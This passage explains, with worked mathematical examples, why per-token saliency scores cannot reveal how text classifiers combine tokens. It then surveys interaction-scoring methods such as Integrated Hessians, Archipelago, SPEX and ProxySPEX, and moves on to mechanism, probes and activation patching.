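According to the 2021 survey, John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran factorial experiments, which try every combination of treatments, at the Rothamsted agricultural station in the 19th century. In 1926, Ronald Fisher stressed that only factorial experiments give information about interactions, though many researchers thought it better to vary one thing at a time. Occlusion also varies one thing at a time, so it doesn't show how tokens interact.

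Whether tokens interact also depends on the choice of output. The three-word sentiment classifier is additive in its class score, where "great" always adds 2.0. Suppose softmax converts that score into a probability, with the score for "negative" fixed at 0. An empty text has a class score of 0.1, the bias, and adding "great" to it raises the probability of "positive" from 0.52 to 0.89. Adding "great" to a text that contains only "slow" produces a larger increase, from 0.25 to 0.71. The examples below all use class scores, so softmax can't cause the interactions in them.

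When two tokens interact, the contribution of one of them has no single value. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) explains that measuring one input's influence requires either fixing the other input or averaging over it. This choice is built into each saliency method. Occlusion keeps the other tokens present, Shapley values average over all subsets of them, and integrated gradients average over the line from the baseline to the input.

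### Different models with the same scores

The argument against reading combination off token scores is short:

1. If two models give a text the same token scores, nobody can tell from those scores which model produced them.
2. For each of the standard saliency methods, there are models that give a text the same token scores but combine its tokens differently.
3. So the token scores of a text do not show how the model combines its tokens.

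We only need to prove that such models exist, and we can do that with two tokens. Our example is three spam filters that react only to "free" and "prize". The first adds half a point for each word present. The second gives a full point if both words are present and nothing otherwise (AND). The third gives a full point if at least one is present (OR). All three give "free prize" a class score of 1 and an empty message a score of 0. The formulas in the table also accept values between 0 and 1, which we need to compute gradients.

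| Filter | Class score $F$ | Both words present | One word deleted | Integrated gradients, each word | Gradient at the text, each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | $(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | $x_1x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| OR | $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

On the line from the empty message to the full one, both inputs equal $\alpha$, which goes from 0 to 1. For the average, the slope for each word is always 1/2. For AND, the slope is $\alpha$, so it rises along the line, and for OR it is $1-\alpha$, so it falls. Over the whole line, all three slopes average 1/2.

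A better formula would not change this result, because it follows from two properties that people want from a saliency method. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, and symmetry requires them to be equal, since the two words play the same part in each filter. Shapley values have both properties, so they also give each word 1/2.

Deleting "prize" halves the message's score under the average filter, reduces it to zero under AND and leaves it unchanged under OR. A spammer who knew only that each word scored 1/2 could not predict which of these would happen.

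The gap widens with more words. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that the Shapley value divides an AND over any set of players equally among them. If a filter requires ten words, each one scores 1/10, the same as in an average of ten words. But deleting one word lowers the AND filter's output from 1 to 0 and the average from 1 to 0.9. *Shapley Sets* (2023) has a mixed example, $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ with all three inputs at 1. Each input scores 1, as it would in the sum $x_1+x_2+x_3$, although setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by 2 and setting $x_1$ to zero lowers it by 1.

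The plain gradient does separate the three filters, but it gives zero to both words under OR, although together they decide the output. Occlusion has the same problem, because if either word is removed, the other still triggers the filter. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) calls this a common pitfall of scores based on deletion, whose size depends on whether a feature combines with the others by AND or by OR.

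Plain gradients can also be the same for models that combine words differently. The AND filter $x_1x_2$ and the additive model $x_1+x_2-1$ both give "free prize" a class score of 1, with a gradient of 1 for each word. Both give 0 when one word is missing. They differ only on the empty message, where AND gives 0 and the additive model gives −1. For "free prize", the OR filter has the same score and gradients as a model that outputs 1 for every message, with a gradient of 0 for each word.

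Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also relies on pairs of models with matching scores, but their models respond differently to small changes to the input, while the filters here respond differently to the removal of a whole word.

### "Not good" and "not bad"

Negation is the textbook case for sentiment. Let $g$ be 1 if "good" is present and $n$ be 1 if "not" is present, and let the class score for "positive" be

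$$f = 2g - 3gn$$

"Good" scores 2 and "not good" scores −1. "Not" alone scores 0, because it has an effect only when "good" is present. The four-score test gives $\delta = -3$, the coefficient of the product.

For integrated gradients, the slope with respect to $g$ is $2-3n$, which goes from 2 to −1 along the line and averages 0.5. The slope with respect to $n$ is $-3g$, which goes from 0 to −3 and averages −1.5. So "good" gets +0.5 and "not" gets −1.5, which add up to −1 as completeness requires. The additive model $0.5g - 1.5n$ gets the same scores.

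Gradient times input uses the slopes at the text itself and gives "good" −1 and "not" −3. Its additive twin is $3 - g - 3n$, which has the same class score and the same slopes at "not good". The three models treat the four possible texts like this:

| Text | $2g - 3gn$ | $0.5g - 1.5n$ | $3 - g - 3n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| good | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| not | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| not good | −1 | −1 | −1 |

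Someone who sees +0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not" will probably conclude that "not" is a negative word and that it outweighs a mildly positive one. That would be right for the model $0.5g - 1.5n$, but both parts are wrong for $2g - 3gn$, where "good" alone adds 2 to the score and "not" has no effect without "good".

The halves appear because these methods split an interaction among its words. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes the rule for Shapley values, which divide each interaction's value equally among its members. The interaction between the two words is worth −3, so each word receives −1.5. "Good" also contributes 2 on its own, so its score is 0.5.

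No fact about the model makes this division correct. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two respected methods divide the same output differently. The function returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients give the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, while the Shapley method gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

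"Not bad" reverses the signs. With $b$ for "bad", the terms are $-2b + 3bn$, so "bad" scores −2 and "not bad" scores +1. Integrated gradients give "bad" −0.5 and "not" +1.5, so "not" now looks like praise. Trained networks handle negation less neatly, as the later discussion of sentiment classifiers shows, but this formula is simple enough to show that neither a badly trained model nor an inaccurate calculation causes the problem.

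### More scores from more methods, texts and inputs

A user could run several saliency methods and compare them. For two tokens, this is enough to test for interaction, because the class scores of the full text and the baseline, together with the two occlusion scores, give all four numbers in the test.

With four tokens it can fail completely. Consider the function

$$h = (x_1 - x_3)(x_2 - x_4)$$

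When all four tokens are present, $h$ is 0, and it stays 0 if any one of them is deleted. Its gradient is zero at the full text and everywhere on the line from the empty baseline to the full text. Adding any multiple of $h$ to a classifier's class score therefore leaves gradients, gradient times input, occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values unchanged. But each copy of $h$ raises the score of a text with only tokens 1 and 2 by 1 point, and lowers the score of a text with only tokens 2 and 3 by 1 point.

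The function $h$ belongs to a large family of games. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (Kiang, 2026) describes this family as a "null space", crediting Kleinberg and Weiss (1985). Every scoring rule that is linear and treats the players alike gives zero to all players in all of these games. Occlusion and Shapley values are both such rules.

Comparing a word's scores across texts gives better evidence of interaction than looking at one text. In an additive model with an empty baseline, integrated gradients give a word the same score in every text. But "not" scores −1.5 in "not good" and +1.5 in "not bad", and it comes first in both, so its position doesn't explain the difference. If these scores are accurate, the model can't be a simple sum of word weights.

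The scores for "not good" and "not bad" don't show how "not" interacts with the next word, though. It might reverse the sign of the word's score and halve it, which turns 2 into −1 and −2 into 1. Or it might move the score 3 points towards the opposite label, which gives the same results. The two rules give different results for a stronger word. If "brilliant" scores 4, "not brilliant" scores −2 under the reversing rule and +1 under the shifting rule.

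The user can also score "not brilliant". Completeness lets a user who scores every subset of a text recover each subset's class score, but running the classifier on the subsets gives the same class scores without a saliency method.

The gradients at every possible input, taken together, do contain the interactions. For example, if the slope for "good" changes when "not" is added, that change is the interaction between the two words. Together with the output at one input, these gradients determine the whole function, since the completeness formula then gives $F(x)$ for any $x$.

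A saliency map, however, covers only one text. The plain gradient is taken at a single point, and integrated gradients average the slopes along a line, so the rising slope of AND and the falling slope of OR both become 1/2. In their 2016 paper, Sundararajan and colleagues also showed the gradients at separate points along the line, before averaging. That display would be enough to distinguish the three filters in the table.

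But even the full record of gradients along the line can't do this in general. The function $x_1x_2 + (x_1-x_2)^2$ is an OR, because it gives 1 if either or both words are present and 0 if neither is. On the line from the baseline to the text, $x_1 = x_2$, so the squared part and its slope are zero, and the function's gradients match those of the AND filter at every point. The two functions differ only away from the line, where one word is more present than the other.

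### Interaction in trained transformers

The limits of one score per token would matter little if trained classifiers were nearly additive, but *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) argues that transformers can't be. The attention weights at each position add up to 1, so an attention block computes a weighted average. The average of one "perfect" is the same as the average of five, but an additive model would have to count the word five times. The paper proves that a transformer without information about token positions can't represent any additive model, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output.

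Real transformers have position information, which in principle lets them count. So Leemann and colleagues also trained standard transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on artificial texts made from ten words and labelled by a rule that adds up a fixed weight for each word. They tested the models on texts that repeated only the word "perfect". The correct score rises with every repetition, but the transformers' outputs stayed almost constant. Simple networks without attention followed the rule fairly well.

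Texts like these are rare even in the artificial training data, so this experiment doesn't show how far a transformer departs from a sum on ordinary reviews. In a second, more realistic example, a BERT model trained on IMDB film reviews gave two pieces of text joined together a score that differed from the sum of their separate scores.

Leemann and colleagues conclude that one number per token is too few and propose two, a value and an importance. A token's value is its effect when it stands alone, and its importance sets how much weight that value gets when other tokens are present. The class score is the weighted average of the values. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a text, this average predicted the classifier's new output with up to 70% less error than the next-best method.

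That is a large improvement, but two fixed numbers per word still can't reproduce the negation example. A weighted average lies between the values it averages. The value of "not" would therefore need to be below −1 for "not good" to score −1 when "good" is worth 2, but above +1 for "not bad" to score +1 when "bad" is worth −2.

### Twenty scores and a million subsets

Perhaps some unknown method could pick better numbers than the existing ones. For the AND filter, it is easy to see how little there is to gain. Suppose the words get scores $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a user predicts the class score of any subset by adding up the scores of its words. The total error over the three non-empty subsets is

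$$|a_1| + |a_2| + |1 - a_1 - a_2|$$

This is never less than 1, whatever the two numbers are. Integrated gradients, with 1/2 and 1/2, already reach that minimum.

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove a lower bound of the same kind for larger functions. They ask how well a network that sums one contribution per feature can match a target made of two products that share some features. In their calculations, the smallest possible total error grew exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth is automatic, because the total covers all subsets of features and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. Still, a sum with one term per product, instead of one per feature, has no error. Scores for pairs and groups of tokens build on the same idea.

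A text of 20 tokens has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ subsets, counting the empty one, and a classifier can give each a different class score. A saliency method returns only 20 numbers. Real classifiers are surely more regular than an arbitrary list of a million scores, but the 20 numbers don't show what those regularities are. If the empty text's score is fixed at zero, the possible lists of class scores form a space of 1,048,575 dimensions. Shapley values determine 20 of these dimensions, so a model's class scores can vary along the other 1,048,555 without changing any token's Shapley value.

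## Scores for pairs and groups of tokens

If one number per token leaves out how tokens combine, the natural repair is to score combinations as well. For a pair, the simplest score is the quantity from the four-score test, known as the mixed difference:

$$\delta = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

In the "not good" example, this is −3, because the phrase scores −1 and the separate effects of its two words add up to 2.

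The mixed difference also distinguishes the three spam filters that had identical token scores. It is 0 for the average, 1 for AND and −1 for OR.

### Second derivatives and the other words in the text

The mixed difference is a second derivative taken in large steps. Tsang and colleagues derive the link by approximating the slope for token 1 twice, once with token 2 present and once without it. The difference between the two slopes, divided by the size of the step in token 2, approximates $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1 \partial x_2$. For the "not good" function $2g - 3gn$, the slope for "good" is $2 - 3n$, and the slope of that with respect to $n$ is −3 everywhere. In a real network the second derivative varies from point to point, and the mixed difference is its total over the whole square of partly present tokens:

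$$\delta = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1\,\partial x_2}\, dx_1\, dx_2$$

In a text with more than two tokens, the mixed difference for a pair can depend on the rest of the text. If a spam filter flags a text only when it contains three particular words, any two of them have a mixed difference of 1 when the third is present and 0 when it is missing. So every method for scoring pairs must specify which other tokens to keep, or how to average over the possible sets of kept tokens.

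### Integrated Hessians

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, built a pair score by applying integrated gradients twice. The first application gives token $i$ its usual score, $\phi_i(x)$. This score changes when the text changes, so it is itself a function of the input and has derivatives. The second application treats $\phi_i$ as the output and finds how much of it comes from token $j$. For two different inputs, this gives

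$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\, \frac{\partial^2 f\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\, d\alpha\, d\beta$$

Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the table of all a function's second derivatives. For text, Janizek and colleagues apply the formula to the embedding values, with an all-zero embedding as the baseline, and add up the results for each pair of words.

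For "not good", the first application gives "good" its score of 0.5 and "not" its score of −1.5. The second application splits each of those scores in two:

| Token | Part due to "good" | Part due to "not" | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.5 |
| not | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |

The four parts add up to −1, the class score of "not good", so completeness also holds for pairs. Janizek and colleagues call the diagonal entries main effects, meaning what remains of a token's score after subtracting its interactions. Here "not" has a main effect of −0.75, although it has no effect alone, and "good" has a main effect of 1.25, although its effect alone is 2. The diagonal entries differ from the effects of the words by themselves because the formula spreads the interaction of −3 evenly over all four cells.

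Integrated Hessians use the same straight-line path as integrated gradients, so they can also give an OR the same score as an AND. For example, the function $x_1x_2 + (x_1 - x_2)^4$ is an OR when each word is either fully present or absent, and its mixed difference is −1, but Integrated Hessians give it a pair score of +0.25, the same as the AND filter's.

Networks built from ReLUs are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula would give no interactions. To avoid this, Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without changing the trained weights.

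#### What the scores found in film reviews

Janizek and colleagues compared two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98.2% confidence. A simpler convolutional network, trained from scratch, classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians gave "not" and "bad" a positive interaction in DistilBERT. The interactions in the convolutional network were mostly negative, such as "movie" with "not" and "movie" with "bad". The scores fit the idea that only DistilBERT had learned this negation.

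Another sentence contained "painfully funny". "Painfully" had a negative token score but a large positive interaction with "funny".

The interaction scores were also positive among the four adjectives in "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", even though each one is negative, because the model's confidence was saturated. DistilBERT was already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and adding the other three adjectives raised this only to 99.84%. Each adjective therefore has a smaller negative effect when the others are present, and this reduction appears as a positive interaction.

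Other scores made no sense to the researchers. "A good" had a negative interaction, which they suggest may come from saturation, an effect of more than two words, or an odd pattern the model had learned. "This english" had a positive interaction, and they wonder whether the training data favours English films. They tested neither these guesses nor the intuitive examples, so being easy to explain is weak evidence that the score for "painfully funny" is more accurate.

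Janizek and colleagues tested pair scores on artificial data by training small networks on sums of known pairwise interactions and comparing the scores for each input with the true interactions. The rank correlation was 0.991 when the interactions were products but only 0.313 when they were minimums and maximums, though that was still the best of the methods they tried. Word pairs in a real classifier could interact in either way.

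### Archipelago: finding interactions and scoring them separately

The positive interaction between insults bothered Tsang and colleagues. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each score −2 alone and −3 together. The mixed difference is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1, so software that colours positive scores green would colour the pair green. The +1 correctly reflects the overlap between the two words' effects, but most readers would take it to mean that the pair counts as praise.

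The Archipelago system uses one score to detect whether tokens interact and another to measure what they contribute. Its detector, ArchDetect, computes the mixed difference for each pair twice, once with all the other tokens present and once with all of them blank. It then squares both results and averages them. Squaring removes the sign, which doesn't matter for detection. The number of classifier runs grows with the square of the length of the text.

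ArchDetect then merges overlapping pairs. If "not" interacts with "very" and "very" interacts with "bad", the three words become one group. The second part of the system, ArchAttribute, blanks everything outside a group $I$ and subtracts the baseline's class score:

$$\phi(I) = f(\text{only the tokens in } I) - f(\text{baseline})$$

"Bad" and "awful" now get −3, and "not good" gets −1. These scores are easy to read because they are the classifier's scores for the phrases alone. However, the −1 for "not good" no longer shows that "good" would have scored 2 without "not".

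Tsang and colleagues compared phrase scores for a BERT classifier with people's ratings of the same phrases in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For the top and bottom 10% of scores, ArchAttribute had a correlation of 0.836 with the ratings, compared with 0.737 for integrated gradients and 0.128 for Integrated Hessians. This is a fair test of which scores match human intuition about phrases, but not of which describe interaction best, because a correct mixed difference for two insults should differ from a rating of how insulting they are.

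Scoring whole phrases has a longer history. In 2018, Murdoch, Liu and Yu introduced contextual decomposition for LSTMs. It divides the numbers inside the network into a part due to a chosen phrase and a part due to everything else. Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended it to other networks and used it to build hierarchies in which words join into phrases and phrases into longer ones. Janizek and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet adapted the method to transformers. Later phrase scores based on sampling worked with BERT, but only for neighbouring words, whereas Archipelago can group words that are far apart.

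Pair scores can still miss interactions among larger groups. Take six tokens and the function

$$q = (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_5)(x_3 - x_6)$$

A text with only tokens 1, 2 and 3 scores 1, and a text with only tokens 2, 3 and 4 scores −1. For the full text of six tokens, every token score is zero, and so are the Integrated Hessians and ArchDetect scores for every pair. ArchDetect fails because it tests each pair only with the other four tokens all present or all blank, and in both cases the third bracket or its equivalent cancels. Tsang and colleagues assume that interactions which need a mixture of present and blank tokens are rare. The function $q$ is artificial, but a method that scores larger groups doesn't have to make that assumption.

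### SPEX: a short list of interactions for a long text

Scoring larger groups takes a lot of computation because there are so many of them. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit of earlier interaction methods at about 20 words or other input features. That limit is slightly low, since the paper's own experiments include pair scores for reviews of up to 63 words, but scores for groups of four were feasible only up to 15 words.

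SPEX works on much longer texts by looking for a short list of interactions that together predict the classifier's output. It masks a different selection of words each time, runs the classifier, and fits a formula to the class scores. The formula is a Fourier representation:

$$f(m) = \sum_{k} (-1)^{\text{number of words of } k \text{ kept in } m}\; F(k)$$

Here $m$ is a masked version of the text and each $k$ is a set of words. A set adds its coefficient $F(k)$ to the output when an even number of its words remain, and subtracts it when an odd number remain. With a coefficient for every set, the formula can reproduce any function of the masks exactly. For "not good", the coefficients are 0.25 for the empty set, −0.25 for "good", 0.75 for "not" and −0.75 for the pair. The pair's coefficient is a quarter of the mixed difference.

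A 1,000-word text has $2^{1000}$ coefficients, far too many to compute. But Kang and colleagues, like several groups before them, found that almost all of them are close to zero in trained language models, and that the large ones usually belong to sets of fewer than five words. This property is called sparsity. It turns the task into a search for perhaps a hundred large coefficients, and SPEX carries out the search in three steps:

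1. **Mix the coefficients into a few totals.** A random matrix generates a batch of 256 masks. A Fourier transform of the 256 class scores gives 256 totals, each of which is the sum of the coefficients of many different word sets. Since few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one large coefficient.
2. **Identify the word set behind a total.** SPEX runs the batch again with some words switched, so that masked words return and kept words disappear. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of switched words. After several such patterns, the sequence of signs identifies the set. The patterns come from a BCH code, which engineers designed to recover messages from noisy channels, so SPEX can often find the right set even when smaller coefficients have corrupted some of the signs.
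3. **Subtract and repeat.** SPEX subtracts each coefficient it finds from the other totals that contain it. This leaves more totals with a single large coefficient, and the search continues until it finds no more.

SPEX uses three random matrices and enough patterns for sets of up to about five words. In the main experiments, this took 21,504 classifier runs for texts of 12 to 36 words and 43,008 for texts of 974 to 1,992 words. Over much of that range, doubling the text length adds only 3,840 runs. The computation needed to score every group of a given size grows much faster.

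#### How well the list predicts the output

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on 160 film reviews with a DistilBERT sentiment classifier. For each review, they made 10,000 new random maskings and measured what they call faithfulness, the share of the variation in the class score that each method could predict. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the method predicted no better than always guessing the average.

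| Words in the review | LIME, single words | Faith-Banzhaf, words and pairs | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 32–63 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 128–255 | 0.63 | not feasible | 0.82 |
| 512–1,013 | 0.61 | not feasible | 0.73 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | not feasible | 0.71 |

Faith-Banzhaf finds the best-fitting formula with a term for each word and each pair of words. In short reviews, adding the pair terms to the single-word terms removes most of the remaining error. A formula with only single-word terms still accounts for well over half of the variation, even in the longest reviews, so ignoring interactions in this classifier loses a lot of information but not most of it.

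Other tasks depend more on combinations. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, so Kang and colleagues scored whole sentences instead of words. For inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, scores for single sentences had a faithfulness of only 0.38. Adding pairs raised it to only 0.63, whereas also adding groups of three raised it to 0.77 and groups of four to 0.84. SPEX reached 0.87. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic over a passage, SPEX reached 0.58 for passages of 32 to 63 words, compared with 0.29 for LIME. For passages of 256 to 511 words, the gap narrowed to 0.48 against 0.43.

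These figures measure prediction on texts with about half their words missing. A method could do well on such texts but describe the model's behaviour on ordinary prose less accurately.

Some interactions are easy to check by hand. In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails". SPEX finds a positive interaction between them, and masking "never" does change the classifier's prediction to negative.

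Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake. They gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". The researchers suggest that the model had learned the famous version too well. That is a reasonable guess, but the interaction shows only that these four words together push the model towards the wrong answer.

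### ProxySPEX: fewer runs of the model

Tens of thousands of runs per text is a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using a second regularity, which is that important interactions tend to contain smaller important interactions. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter as a group, then "never" and "fails" probably matter as a pair. For 20 sentiment examples and 20 image-caption examples, Butler and colleagues took the sets of words or image patches with the largest coefficients and removed one word or patch at a time from each set. The smaller set was also among those with the largest coefficients more than 80% of the time.

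ProxySPEX masks words at random, runs the model on the masked texts, and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the outputs. A decision tree repeatedly splits the texts by whether a given word is present, and boosting adds many trees together, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Trees suit interactions in which at least one word also has an effect by itself, because a tree can split first on that word and then on a second word that changes its effect.

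ProxySPEX can calculate a tree's Fourier coefficients exactly without running the original model again. At each split, it combines the two branches' coefficients for each set of words. Half their sum becomes the coefficient for that set, and half their difference becomes the coefficient for the set plus the word tested at the split. It then keeps only the largest coefficients, and about 200 were enough to preserve the accuracy of the full list.

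Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally faithful results. For a 256-word review, they used between 4,096 and 16,384 runs, while SPEX at its main setting uses 35,328 for a text of that length. Computing time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX was on average 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, which fits one weight per word or other input feature. The sentiment test used only 20 reviews, so its exact margin is uncertain.

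Knowing the interactions also helped to identify important words. Butler and colleagues used each method to choose a group of words to remove, and removing the groups chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output more than removing those chosen with LASSO. The OR filter shows why this can happen, since only a method that accounts for the interaction between the two words can predict that removing both will change the output.

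The shortcut fails when a large interaction has no smaller ones inside it. In the function $q$, no single token has an effect on average, so a tree has no basis for choosing which of the six to split on first. Yet $q$ has only eight nonzero coefficients, all for sets of three tokens, and SPEX searches for short lists like this. Butler and colleagues ran a similar test with ten random interactions of five features each, and the trees performed badly.

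### What a score of −3 depends on

Pair and group scores recover information that token scores lose, and for short film reviews they recover nearly all of it. Like token scores, they depend on how the user removes a word. In the "not good" example, the user replaces words with a blank. If the user replaces "not" with "very" instead, and "very good" scores 3 and "very" alone scores 0, the mixed difference is −1 − 0 − 3 + 0 = −4.

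The choice of score matters as much. With the same classifier and blank baseline, the pair in "not good" gets −3 from the mixed difference, which measures how far the pair's effect departs from the sum of the two words' separate effects. Integrated Hessians gives −0.75, which is one share of that departure, and ArchAttribute gives −1, which is the total effect of the phrase. A user needs to know which formula produced a number to know which of these it measures.

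Longer lists are also harder to read. SPEX kept an average of 370 coefficients for reviews of 8 to 15 words. Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues both name this difficulty as a limitation and call for better ways to display interactions.

Even a correct list of these scores doesn't show how the classifier computes its output. A network that subtracts 3 when it detects "not" and "good" together has a mixed difference of −3, and so does one that multiplies the value of "good" by −½ whenever "not" is present. Further masking of these two words can't distinguish the networks, because both give the same output for every combination.

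## Mechanism: why token scores do not describe the steps inside the model

Suppose a researcher ran a classifier on every possible text and recorded every class score. The record would capture the effect of every token and every interaction between tokens, so it would fully describe the model's input-output function, the rule that pairs each text with its class scores. But it would not show the mechanism, which is how the model gets from the text to the scores.

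### Two networks for "not good"

Let $g$ and $n$ be numbers between 0 and 1 for how far "good" and "not" are present. Two small networks both begin by computing

$$h = \max(0,\; g + n - 1)$$

which is 1 when both words are fully present and 0 when either is missing. Network A then outputs

$$F_A = 2g - 3h$$

Network B takes an extra step. It first computes $p$, which stands for "good and not negated", and uses it for the output:

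$$p = \max(0,\; g - h), \qquad F_B = 2p - h$$

Network A always adds 2 points for "good" and subtracts 3 if "not" also appears. Network B adds 2 points for praise only if it is not negated, and subtracts 1 point if it is.

The two networks have the same output for every $g$ and $n$ in the range. Since $n$ is at most 1, $h$ is never larger than $g$, so $p$ is $g - h$, and $2(g-h) - h = 2g - 3h$. Both networks give 2 for "good", 0 for "not" and −1 for "not good".

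The two networks also have the same token scores for "not good". On the first half of the line from the empty text, $h$ is 0 and the slopes for "good" and "not" are 2 and 0. On the second half, the slopes are −1 and −3. Integrated gradients average these slopes to +0.5 for "good" and −1.5 for "not" in both networks, and the Shapley values equal these averages. Occlusion gives −1 and −3 in both, and the mixed difference for the pair is −3 in both.

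The two networks' plain gradients agree wherever they exist, but at "not good" $g - h$ is exactly 0, which is the corner of network B's second ReLU, where the slope jumps. Standard software uses a slope of 0 at the corner, so it would report −1 for "not" in network B and −3 in network A. With $n$ at 0.99, the gradient for "not" is −3 in both networks.

We can tell the networks apart only by changing something inside them. If we cut only the direct link from $h$ to the output and run both networks on "not good", network A outputs 2 because nothing takes the points away, while network B outputs 0 because $p$ is still 0.

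The difference can matter even to someone who sees only the network's outputs. If an unusual input pushed $n$ up to 2 with $g$ at 1, network A would output −4 and network B would output −2. No test within the normal range would have predicted this, but it follows from the formulas. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, lists the need for guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs among the main reasons to study mechanism.

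### Implementation invariance

Implementation invariance requires that networks with the same outputs for every input get the same token scores, so scores that satisfy it cannot tell such networks apart. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the requirement by arguing that dividing credit for an output among the inputs has nothing to do with how the network is built. Training can also produce different weights that compute the same function, depending on where it starts, and they think it undesirable for the scores to change as a result.

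Occlusion and Shapley values meet this requirement because they use only outputs. Gradients meet it because the chain rule adds up the effects along every route from an input to the output. When both words are mostly present, "not" affects network B's output by two routes, a direct one from $h$ with a slope of −1 and one through $p$ with a slope of −2. In network A, it has a single route with a slope of −3. The gradient for "not" is therefore −3 in both networks, and it doesn't show which routes produced that total.

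Integrated gradients average these totals, so they can't recover the routes either. Nor can scores for pairs and groups, because they depend only on the function's outputs or derivatives. With an empty baseline, all these methods stay within the range where networks A and B are equivalent. A better baseline within that range or a more exact integral would still give both networks the same scores.

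### Scores that depend on the internals

Some saliency methods are not implementation invariant, so this argument might not seem to apply to them. DeepLIFT compares each internal unit's value on the text with its value on a baseline, and passes credit backwards using ratios of these differences instead of derivatives. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the layers using rules that keep the total constant. The chain rule doesn't hold for such ratios in general, so the scores can depend on the steps the model uses to compute its output.

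Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two equivalent networks:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Both networks output 1 for $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$. With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT scores the inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in the network on the left, and 2 and −1 in the one on the right. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 in both.

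So DeepLIFT's scores do reflect some of the model's internals, but a reader can't work backwards from 2 and −1 to the steps that produced them. The plain sum $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1 - x_2$ also outputs 1 for these inputs and gets the same DeepLIFT scores, though it has no ReLU and no intermediate step. A method that reduces the whole computation to one number per token doesn't show the steps, even if its scores depend on them.

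Both methods compute values for the internal units as they work back to the tokens. Those values could be evidence about the mechanism, but highlighted text doesn't show them.

### Probes: what a researcher can read from the activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and output. A probe is a simple model, often a logistic regression, trained to predict some property of the text from these numbers. For example, to test for sentiment, a researcher runs the network on positive and negative sentences, saves the activations at one layer, and trains the probe on some of them. If the probe is accurate on the rest, sentiment can be read from the activations at that layer.

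A probe can find information in a network that the network does not use. For example, a probe on network A could read "good and not negated" perfectly by subtracting $h$ from $g$, even though network A never computes that value as a step. A researcher who found this probe might wrongly conclude that network A works like network B.

A powerful probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Ferrando and colleagues describe a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the probe again on random labels. If the probe does well on those too, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

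To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to remove information about that property from the activations and see whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues report an experiment in which removing part-of-speech information made a language model much worse at predicting text. This is better evidence that the model uses parts of speech than any accuracy figure, though it doesn't show what the model does with them.

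### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching tests a chosen part of the network by giving it a value from a different text. The part might be a whole layer, a single unit, or an attention head, one of several units in an attention block that each compute their own weighted sum. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two texts that differ in one respect, such as "very good" and "not good". Keeping the same number of tokens makes their positions match.
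2. Run the model on the source text and save the activation of the chosen part.
3. Run the model on the target text, but put the saved activation in place of the one it would have computed. Everything later in the network then responds to the change.
4. Compare the class score with the score from an ordinary run on the target text.

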